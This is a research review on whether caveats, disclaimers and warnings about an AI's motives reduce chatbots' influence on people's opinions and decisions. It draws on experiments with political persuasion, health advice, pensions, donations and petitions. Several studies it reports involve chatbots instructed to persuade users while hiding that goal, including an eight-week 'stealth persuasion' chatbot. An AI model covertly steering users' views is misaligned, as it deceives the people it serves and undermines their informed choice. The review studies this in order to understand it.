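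A rule about accuracy also protects people only when the truth favours one side. An AI could build a strong case for or against the scrappage scheme from true statements alone, by choosing which ones to include. Limiting that influence takes a rule about balance. But a rule that demanded equal space would create false balance when applied to a conspiracy theory. Anthropic's instruction to stay accurate, and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus, deals with both problems in principle, but it depends on the model judging correctly which questions are still open.

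### What it would take to test a caveat

Studies in which an AI argues a case measure how much the AI can influence people. They can't show on their own how much a caveat would reduce that influence, because they don't test the same answer with the caveat added.

Comparing an advocate chatbot with a neutral one doesn't isolate the effect of a caveat, because the two differ in too many ways. The advocate picks a side, selects facts that support it, and can answer the user's objections. A caveat such as "unless the frame has rusted through" changes one condition and leaves the rest of the case intact. The difference between the two chatbots also doesn't set limits on the caveat's effect, because research on human messages suggests that including an objection with a good rebuttal can make a conclusion more persuasive than leaving the objection out.

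A direct test would use one model and five versions of the scrappage answer:

1. A verdict in favour, with eight supporting facts.
2. The same answer, plus four objections without replies.
3. The same answer, plus four objections with replies.
4. The eight facts and four objections, with no verdict.
5. No answer.

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the objections, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of adding the replies. The second and fourth differ only in the verdict. The researchers should write the opening answer for each version themselves, because a chatbot might add facts to one version and drop them from another. They could let half the participants ask follow-up questions to see whether conversation changes the result. They should ask participants for a rating from 0 to 100 as well as a choice.

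A study would have to be large to detect whether adding objections to an answer weakens its effect. Suppose the plain answer raises support from 50% to 60%, and the objections remove a quarter of that gain, leaving support at 57.5%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 6,100 people in each of the two groups, if each person makes one choice. Aldahoul and colleagues collected 6,072 choices across all six of their conditions.

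## Do warnings about the AI reduce its influence, and for how long?

Warnings that give people a reason to suspect an AI's motives or loyalties have reduced its influence on political opinions by roughly a quarter to a half. Labels and notices that tell people only that they are talking to an AI, or that AI is imperfect, have had little or no effect. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the reduction lasts. Older experiments with human messages suggest that a warning's effect can fade faster than the argument's, especially if the warning came after the argument.

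Unlike a hedge, a warning about the source applies to everything the source produces. A car owner who learns that a dealer runs the assistant has a reason to doubt every recommendation to replace the car, including the correct ones.

### Telling people the AI is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which replied three times. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view and not to make up evidence.

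Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

- **No information.** A blank waiting screen.
- **A general notice.** AI companies use diverse training data and try to reduce bias, but no system is perfectly neutral. People should treat its answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
- **A targeted warning.** ChatGPT's training data favour the other party. Republicans read about a left-wing skew and Democrats about a right-wing one.
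- **A stronger targeted warning.** The same, plus true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the group given no information, 0.93 after the targeted warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The targeted warning therefore reduced the change by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the stronger one by 28% (16% to 40%). The general notice had no detectable effect. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

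The warnings may have removed a somewhat larger share of the AI's effect, because some people who had just endorsed a mistaken belief would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that drift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the stronger warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.0, or 34% of the AI's effect.

People also wrote more and argued back more after the stronger warning, according to another AI model that compared pairs of transcripts. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that people disengaged or dismissed the AI's points. The warned participants apparently resisted by putting in more effort, although the experiment can't show that the arguing caused the smaller change.

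### Telling people the AI may have orders to persuade

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that didn't mention political parties. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

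In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some read only the general warning, while others also read which side the researchers had told the AI to argue for.

| Warning in the second study | Reduction in opinion change | 95% interval |
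|---|---|---|
| General | 3.2 points | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| General, plus the AI's assigned side | 3.5 points | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Naming the side made no detectable difference. But by a rough calculation, the study could have missed a difference of about 3 points between the two warnings, which is as large as the effect of either warning.

Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand report that warnings cut the AI's effect by 48% (37% to 59%), a figure that averages percentage reductions across topics. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.1 (0.7 to 3.4). Opinions in the unwarned groups moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a cut of about a quarter.

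The two methods can disagree because a small drop in points is a large percentage drop on a topic where the AI had little effect to begin with. Suppose a warning cuts the movement on one topic from 4 points to 2 and on another from 16 to 14. The average reduction is 31%, but the warning removes only 20% of the total movement. "About half" is therefore less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The estimate of a quarter is also rough, because the 8.4-point estimate could be off by 8 points in either direction.

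Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a larger effect in points in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as an AI, modelled on the disclosure that EU law has required since August 2026. A third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and quoted the instructions, including the order to hide that goal.

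Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. People who saw the full disclosure also argued more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't become noticeably angrier. They could stop after two rounds of conversation but wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

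### What separates the warnings that worked

The table shows the three experiments on one scale. The figures for the AI label, the general notice and the full disclosure are rough calculations, made by dividing the effect in points by the change in the unwarned group.

| What people learned | Share of opinion change removed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 0% | −17% to 16% |
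| No AI is perfectly neutral (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| Its training data favour the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| The same, plus the chief executive's politics (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate (Orchinik and Rand) | 46% | 33% to 58% |
| This chatbot's goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 54% | 35% to 73% |

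The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. Even without it, 98–99% knew they had talked to an AI. The notice about neutrality may have failed because it was partly reassuring, as it mentioned diverse data and companies working to reduce bias. The other four warnings all gave people reason to think the AI might be pushing them towards one side. This fits a 1994 theory by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright that people resist persuasion more once they recognise it as such.

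A general warning can therefore still work, as long as it mentions a motive. But no single experiment compared general warnings that mention a motive with those that don't, and the experiments differed in topics, models and countries. The effect of the full disclosure is also hard to interpret, because people may have reacted more to the chatbot's orders to keep its goal secret than to the goal itself.

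The most effective warning tells users that the AI is trying to change their minds. Developers can't simply copy it into ordinary products, because most everyday answers come from an assistant that hasn't been instructed to persuade the user, and the warning would be false.

### Whether accurate answers lose influence too

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that warnings can make accurate answers less persuasive. Their AI argued truthfully for the mainstream view in economics, and the stronger warning left about 12 more people in every 100 still holding some version of a belief that most economists consider wrong. The AI became less persuasive to supporters of both political parties, because each group read that it leaned towards the other party.

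In this experiment, people argued more against truthful arguments and still ended up less persuaded. They may have been looking for reasons to reject the AI's case rather than testing it. In principle, arguing back could protect people mainly from bad arguments, since these should hold up worse under questioning than good ones.

In Orchinik and Rand's studies, the warning lowered trust in generative AI as a whole by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. They take the more hopeful view that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But general trust is a poor guide to whether people will discount a particular accurate answer, such as one about rent control. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, trust in chatbots fell only slightly (d = −0.10) while the AI lost over a quarter of its influence.

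A direct test would give people the same warning whether the AI they talk to argues for a true claim or a false one. The conspiracy-theory experiment by Costello and colleagues already has an AI arguing each side, so it would need only an added warning.

### "AI can make mistakes"

The permanent disclaimer under a chat window is far more common than any of these warnings, but the evidence on it is weaker. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans view five health conversations with an AI. One group saw the usual footer, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read cards that each described a risk of language models and gave an example of a flawed health answer, and rated how important each risk was.

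The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI risks in general. Explaining how the technology produces these errors may have lowered it slightly further, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone saw either the footer or the cards, so the experiment shows that detailed warnings reduce trust more than a footer does, but it can't show whether a footer reduces trust at all.

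Lower trust did not make people more confident in deciding when to use an AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the footer, a difference that could be chance. The cards did shift people's preferences away from AI and towards a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. People preferred the AI for companionship when lonely, whichever warning they had seen.

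Two smaller studies compared answers with and without disclaimers, but neither could isolate the disclaimer's effect. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for replies without one. The 89% figure was for a reply that advised ignoring heartburn because it is "never dangerous". Most participants recognized that this was wrong, so they probably wanted a second opinion because of the bad advice, not the disclaimer.

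In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer on each short text had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for bold text at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top, 3.23 for small text at the end and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so their ratings can't be an accurate measure of its effect. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more believable, which is plausible, but one comment can't show how common that reaction is.

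Forcing people to read a disclaimer may not be enough either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment with 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Some pop-ups warned of specific problems, such as AI making a writer's political opinion seem more extreme. None of the pop-ups reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

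### Noticing a warning and getting used to it

People can notice a warning without reacting to it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of those who saw the AI label remembered it, but it had no measurable effect. Almost 30% of those who saw no label also said they had seen one. They may have been guessing, or they may have assumed this chat had a label because they had seen so many elsewhere.

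Finding out whether people grow used to AI disclaimers takes repeated exposure. Todkar suggests that people already ignore banners at the top of AI answers, but the evidence comes from a single session, with a rating of 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 without a disclaimer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their full disclosure may lose force as people get used to it, but they didn't test this. A better study would randomly switch a disclaimer on or off for regular users and compare how often they accept wrong answers in the first week and the tenth.

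Denecke and Gabarron cite recent work showing that many commercial chatbots have dropped medical disclaimers altogether. Companies may therefore remove these warnings from medical advice before researchers establish whether they reduce the AI's influence.

### The sleeper effect

Even if a warning works at first, its effect may fade. Hovland's wartime team found that one Army film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they watched it than five days after. The team called this a sleeper effect and suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source, then forgotten the source and kept the message.

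Later researchers proposed two refinements. People may still remember the warning if asked about it, but no longer connect it with the argument. Or the warning and the argument may both fade, but the warning faster. In all three accounts, the warning stops reducing the argument's influence.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets in which people received a message and a reason to doubt it. Researchers measured agreement soon after the message and again an average of 18 days later. In most data sets, the reason for doubt was an untrustworthy source. In others, it was a note telling people that the message was wrong.

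| What people received | Change in agreement over time (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| A message with a reason to doubt it | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

On average, then, agreement rose no more among people who were warned than among people who had read nothing. The gap in persuasive effect between trusted and distrusted messages still narrowed, because trusted messages lost some of their effect while distrusted ones kept theirs.

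A real rise appeared only when a message that was persuasive by itself was followed by a warning that cancelled most of its effect at first. People also had to be able and motivated to think about what they read.

| Change in agreement among warned people (d) | Warning before the message | Warning after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
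| Readers knew little or a moderate amount about the topic | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Readers knew a lot about the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The rise was similar (d = 0.26) when the topic mattered to readers personally and the warning came last. Careful readers were more prone to the effect, perhaps because people have to take in the arguments properly to remember them weeks later. A warning given first may work differently because people read the whole message with it in mind.

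The sleeper effect also seems to depend on whether people remember the warning. Eleven data sets show how many people could still recall or recognise it at the follow-up. In ten of them, fewer than 10% of people could, and the effect was larger where fewer people remembered.

These results are less firm than the size of the review suggests, because the typical warned group had only 27 people and most of the comparisons are between different studies. The rebound was larger when people got a note that the message was wrong (0.22) than when the source was untrustworthy (0.02), but the notes always came after the message, so part of that difference is due to placement.

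### A caveat at the end of an AI answer

A disclaimer at the end of an answer meets some of these conditions, because it follows the argument and someone who has asked for advice usually cares about the topic. But the answer's influence can rebound only if the warning reduced it, and "AI can make mistakes" seems to reduce it very little.

A strong warning is more likely to fade if it comes after the chat. Suppose someone learns only after a persuasive chat that a campaign had told the AI to change their mind. With the standard deviation of 25 points used earlier, a rebound of d = 0.25 is about 6 points, almost as much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full disclosure removed. The late warning could then lose most of its effect within weeks. Their disclosure came before the chat, and the meta-analysis found no rebound for warnings given beforehand, so an early warning about the source is safer.

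The prediction is less clear for a specific caveat, because "unless the frame has rusted through" is part of the advice, not a reason to distrust the adviser. The closest evidence in the meta-analysis is a 1963 study by Papageorgis, who put reservations about the conclusion in the text itself. Agreement with one message rose over time (d = 0.24) and agreement with another fell (d = −0.09), each with a margin of error of about ±0.6. The study can't show whether people forget such reservations faster than the conclusion.

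Still, an owner who remembers "repair it" and forgets the rust could make an expensive mistake. Putting the condition first, as in "If the frame is sound, repair it", might help, because the advice then makes little sense without the condition. An owner who checks the frame the same day doesn't need to remember the caveat. One who waits a month can reopen the conversation, which participants in the sleeper experiments could not do.

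### Caveats lost in summaries

A caveat can also be lost before it reaches the person who needs it. The owner may tell a partner that "the AI said to repair it", or ask an assistant to shorten a long answer to one line. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every retelling keeps the verdict but each has only an 80% chance of keeping the caveat. After three retellings, about half the versions would still include the caveat (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

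This loss differs from the sleeper effect because the partner never heard the warning, rather than forgetting it, and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A short summary also makes the advice sound more certain than the original, which tends to make it more persuasive.

A summary can safely leave out "AI can make mistakes", but leaving out the condition about rust would give some owners the wrong advice. Counting missing caveats would not capture this difference. A more useful test would have people and AI models summarise versions of the same answer with the condition at the start, inside the verdict or at the end. New readers of each summary would then be asked whether to repair a car with a rusted frame.

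## Do caveats change what people do?

Caveats probably change some decisions, but nobody knows how many, because studies that record what people do have rarely varied the caveats. Evidence about belief isn't enough to estimate the number, because a hedge that removes a quarter of an answer's effect on belief may remove much more or much less than a quarter of its effect on action, depending on how sure people need to be before they act.

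### How sure people need to be

Suppose many owners ask an AI whether to repair their eight-year-old cars. After reading the answer, each owner has some confidence, from 0 to 100, that repair is the better choice, and books the repair if that confidence is above a threshold. Confidence averages 70 after a plain verdict and 65 after a hedged one, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

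If the threshold is 60, the hedge cuts the share of owners who book from about 75% to 63%. If the threshold is 40, the share falls only from about 98% to 95%. The hedge lowers every owner's belief by 5 points in both cases, but it changes the decision only for owners whose belief would otherwise be less than 5 points above the threshold. Many more owners are in that range when the threshold is 60 than when it is 40.

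An owner who weighs the costs and benefits would set the threshold at

loss if repair is wrong / (loss if repair is wrong + gain if repair is right)

If a good repair saves £600 and a bad one wastes £400, the repair is worth trying when the chance of a good one is above 400/1,000, or 40%. If the amounts are swapped, that threshold is 60%. Ringing a doctor about chest pain takes little effort and could save a life, so the threshold is very low, and a "probably" in the advice to ring should deter hardly anyone.

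Suppose owners who get no answer have an average belief of 50. The plain verdict then raises belief by 20 points and the hedged one by 15, so the hedge removes 25% of the effect on belief.

| Belief needed to act | Act with no answer | Act after a plain verdict | Act after a hedged verdict | Share of the effect on action lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| 60 | 25% | 75% | 63% | 24% |
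| 80 | 2% | 25% | 16% | 41% |

When people need to be nearly certain before they act, caveats cause the largest proportional drop in how many do, because most of those persuaded by a plain conclusion are only just certain enough to act.

A hedge could also change the threshold for acting. An owner might read "probably" as permission to wait, and so want to be 65% sure before booking instead of 60%. If the average belief stayed at 70%, the share who book would still fall from 75% to 63%, but a study that measured only belief would find no effect.

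### Certainty and mixed feelings

Two owners who both rate repair at 70 may not be equally likely to book it if only one is sure of that rating. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour. Certainty was one of five features of an attitude that made a relatively large difference to this correlation. By a rough calculation, if certainty had the average effect of those five, the correlation would be about 0.5 among people who are sure of their attitude and about 0.2 among people who aren't.

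Glasman and Albarracín's *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* examined how the way people form attitudes affects whether those attitudes predict behaviour, across 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 people. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were easy to recall, stable over time and confidently held. They also predicted it better when they were based on one-sided rather than two-sided information. An answer with an "on the other hand" might therefore leave someone just as favourable to its conclusion but less likely to act on it.

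A weaker link means that people's attitudes predict their actions less well. Keen people may act less often and reluctant people more often, so the total number who act need not fall. *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity*, a 2026 study of Chinese adolescents, shows this pattern in intentions to exercise. Teenagers with mixed feelings did not have significantly weaker intentions overall. But a one-point difference in attitude went with a difference in later intention of 0.67 points among those with few mixed feelings and 0.49 among those with many, about 27% less. The study measured intentions rather than exercise itself, and it didn't create the mixed feelings experimentally, so something else about these teenagers could explain the difference.

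*Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence* gives several reasons why weak attitudes predict behaviour poorly. They may not last until it is time to act, they may come to mind less readily, or people may consider them less relevant to the decision. The first reason suggests that a caveat should matter more for an owner who plans to ring the garage next month than for one who is ringing now.

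Mixed feelings can also push people towards action. *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions* confirmed that mixed feelings reduce moderate actions, but found that they can increase support for extreme ones, apparently because people try to make up for the discomfort of being torn. Most advice that people get from an assistant concerns moderate actions, so mixed feelings are more likely to discourage people from acting on it.

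### A trial of personal advice

The best evidence that people act on AI advice in their own lives comes from a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

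Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points with a margin of error from 10 to 22. The control group had discussed hobbies, and GPT-4o made suggestions in those conversations too, so the difference doesn't show how many people acted because of the AI. Someone who had already planned to exercise more could also truthfully report following advice to exercise.

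The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. Many people evidently followed it anyway. But the trial can't show what effect the warning had, because there was no group without it. Without the warning, the share who followed the advice might have been 76%, or 90%. If the researchers had dropped the warning for a random half of the people who discussed problems, they could have detected a difference as small as about 5 or 6 percentage points.

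They did randomly vary three features of the AI's instructions:

| Feature | Effect on following the advice |
|---|---|
| Access to the person's details and answers | Rose from 73.6% to 77.7% |
| Actionable rather than general advice | No reliable effect |
| Safety-oriented instructions | No reliable effect |

The safety-oriented instructions were not a direct test of caveats, because they drew on approaches from psychological therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy and goal-setting, and did not simply tell the AI to hedge. They slightly reduced the number of suggestions the AI made relative to the length of the conversation. Judging by the margin of error for personal details, which comes from a comparison of groups of the same size, the trial could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

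A separate AI screened every reply and blocked the 0.09% that were potentially harmful. The screening was sensible, but it removed the cases in which a caution would be most useful, so the trial can't show whether cautious people are better at rejecting bad advice.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. More than 60% acted on suggestions that an AI grader rated as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. The threshold formula allows a more charitable explanation. A career change can do more harm than a new morning routine, but it can also do more good, and if the harm and the good grow in proportion, the threshold doesn't change. The trial did not assign people to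 high or low stakes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Two to three weeks later, people who had discussed a problem were no better or worse off on average than people who had discussed hobbies. A caveat that stopped some of them from following the advice might therefore have done little harm to their well-being. The result probably doesn't apply to advice about a drug interaction or a tax deadline, where a right answer can matter a lot.

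### Following advice part of the way

Many decisions have no threshold because people choose how much to do. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 investment products. Participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Their final choice affected a real bonus of up to 30,000 won, based on simulated returns.

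About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, the revisers made about half of the recommended change. The average weight of advice (the share of the recommended change that a person made) was 0.41 across all participants.

The experiment also included a stronger measure of influence, based on randomly giving half the participants an aggressive recommendation and half a conservative one. The two groups' final portfolios were 37% as far apart as the recommendations, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%. The chance to reconsider can't explain that gap, because both groups had it.

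None of the recommendations came with a caveat, but half came with a short paragraph explaining how the portfolio balanced growth and stability. With the explanation, 41% of the difference between the recommendations carried over to people's choices, compared with 32% without it. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 4 percentage points to an increase of 22, so the experiment doesn't establish whether explaining advice makes people act on it more.

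A caveat could reduce the AI's influence here in two ways. If only 70% of people revised their portfolios instead of 81%, the average weight would fall from 0.41 to about 0.36. It would fall by the same amount if 81% still revised but made only 44% of the recommended change. Because both produce the same average, a study of caveats should report the share of people who revise and how much of the recommended change they make.

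Some people already underrated the AI's advice. After deciding, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify ignoring the advice. Even so, a general disclaimer could give such people another reason to trust a portfolio they already overrate.

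A specific caveat might do better, such as the AI adding that anyone who expects to need the money within five years should hold more of the low-risk products. Choi and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment, showing that sentence to a random half of participants, and checking whether it changed the portfolios of people close to retirement but not those of other participants.

### Donations and petitions

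An AI can also get people to give away real money. In the last of four experiments on AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had each person chat with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterward, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for this charity.

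Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly found that written appeals by AI raised more money than appeals by people.

Neither study varied caveats, so they show only that an AI can influence a small financial decision. A caveat such as "some of this money pays for administration" could reduce the number of donors, the size of their gifts, or both. In the debating experiments, the AI used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but also fewer words of emphasis. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage in changing opinions, so that advantage doesn't seem to come from hedging less. However, the researchers inferred this from transcripts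 and did not vary the hedging themselves.

The effect on giving was also short-lived. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much those people donated. A caveat in a fundraising chat would therefore be most likely to change the decision made right after the chat.

Petitions give a clearer warning against using belief to predict action. Across two experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that talking to a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people:

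| AI's strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined | 23.7 points |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 points |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Of the eight strategies, giving facts changed opinions of the petition the most and signing the least. The strategies differed more in their effects on opinions, where the largest effect was over ten times the smallest, than on signing, where it was about one and a half times the smallest. If caveats work like these strategies, they should change what people think more than what they do. That is a guess, because a caveat gives people a reason to hold back and none of the eight strategies did.

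The result also complicates earlier advice about hedged answers. Hedging made people believe brief AI answers less, and extra facts restored much of that belief, but they may not restore the action that hedging also reduced. Telling someone to "ring the garage tomorrow and ask for a quote" might do more to get a car repaired than giving them another fact about the price of new cars.

An AI can also change what people believe with little effect on what they do. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, Costello and colleagues found that AIs arguing for and against a theory both changed belief, but the one arguing for it had little effect on the mock social media posts people wrote, while the one arguing against it changed them greatly.

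### Advice with and without reasons

If people act on a recommendation because of the reasons for it, a caveat that weakens those reasons should make them less likely to act. But they may mainly follow the recommendation itself. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find you could get $300 online.

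In the third study, 663 people in the UK gave an initial answer, read advice to take the selfish option and answered again. One group read advice that gave good reasons. A second group read advice that gave no reasons but restated the dilemma to keep the length similar. A third group read advice that gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

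The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding good reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none.

Krügel and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Justification optional*, a study of 1,269 people. Participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with a justification, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a person.

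On this account, a caveat would reduce the influence of advice only if readers took it as a sign that something was wrong with the advice. "Sell it online, unless you've already taken your uncle's money" sounds sensible, so the caveat might not reduce its influence. However, neither experiment included a caveat. Both also measured judgements about dilemmas rather than actions, and someone who moves a slider towards selling online may still honour the deal with a real uncle. The finding may not hold outside moral dilemmas, since extra facts did make AI answers more persuasive on factual and political questions. People can already see most of what matters in the laptop dilemma, so good reasons may have given them little new information.

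Another study by Landes and colleagues suggests that lower trust may not change behaviour. Some people first got tangential and inappropriate answers from the AI, while others got good ones. Those who saw the bad answers trusted the AI much less and said they would be less willing to follow it. Both groups then got the same advice from the AI, and it influenced them about equally. A disclaimer that lowers ratings of trust could likewise fail to change what people do with the next answer.

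One experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), observed what people actually did. They followed AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty but not AI-written advice that encouraged honesty. Telling them the advice came from an AI didn't change how likely they were to follow it, which agrees with the finding that a plain AI label doesn't reduce political persuasion. The experiment also suggests that people welcome advice to do what they already want to do. If so, they may find a caveat easy to ignore.

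Two experiments described earlier come closest to varying the wording and measuring a decision. But Kim and colleagues' participants answered medical quiz questions rather than choosing a treatment, and Gaertig and Simmons' participants bet on a statistical model's forecasts. Neither experiment compared what people did after an AI gave them personal advice with and without a caveat.

### Whether experiments overstate AI's influence

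Most of these experiments paid people to read an AI's messages closely. In ordinary life, people can ignore an AI, ask it about something else or close the window. Researchers disagree about how much an AI would still persuade them under those conditions.

The strongest evidence for the sceptics is a field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

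| Treatment | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a two-way policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since it had to wait for the subject to come up. This limits what the experiment shows about how persuasive each argument was, but the subject would come up the same way with an ordinary chatbot.

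Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also sees attention as the main obstacle. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving, but the total is still far above the near-zero cost of generating the text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these systems, so their effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. But private conversations leave few public traces, so a modest effect could be hard to see.

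Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend outside the lab, but stresses that AI's persuasive ability is hard to measure. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers ran several of the experiments, also describes the real-world impact as uncertain.

On the other side, the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* points out that changes in attitude can last for weeks and that people already use AI in influence operations. Its use in these operations shows that someone thinks AI is worth using, not that it works. The claim about lasting changes has better support. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people 5 to 10 months after their political conversations with AI, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. Kalla's own result for open persuasion is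 also large, so the two sides disagree more about how often such conversations happen than about what an AI can do in one.

That disagreement matters less when people ask for advice. Someone who types "Should I repair my car?" has already given the assistant their attention and wants a recommendation. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask AI for personal advice, and many of their participants reported acting on such advice at home or at work.

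The more influence the AI has, the more a caveat can reduce it. If a caveat removed a quarter of that influence, it would reduce the effect by about 5 percentage points after one of Kalla's open conversations and by about a quarter of a point after eight weeks of stealth persuasion. When a user asks for advice about a car or a pension, the effect is probably closer to that of the open conversation, because the user is paying attention and knows that the AI is recommending something.
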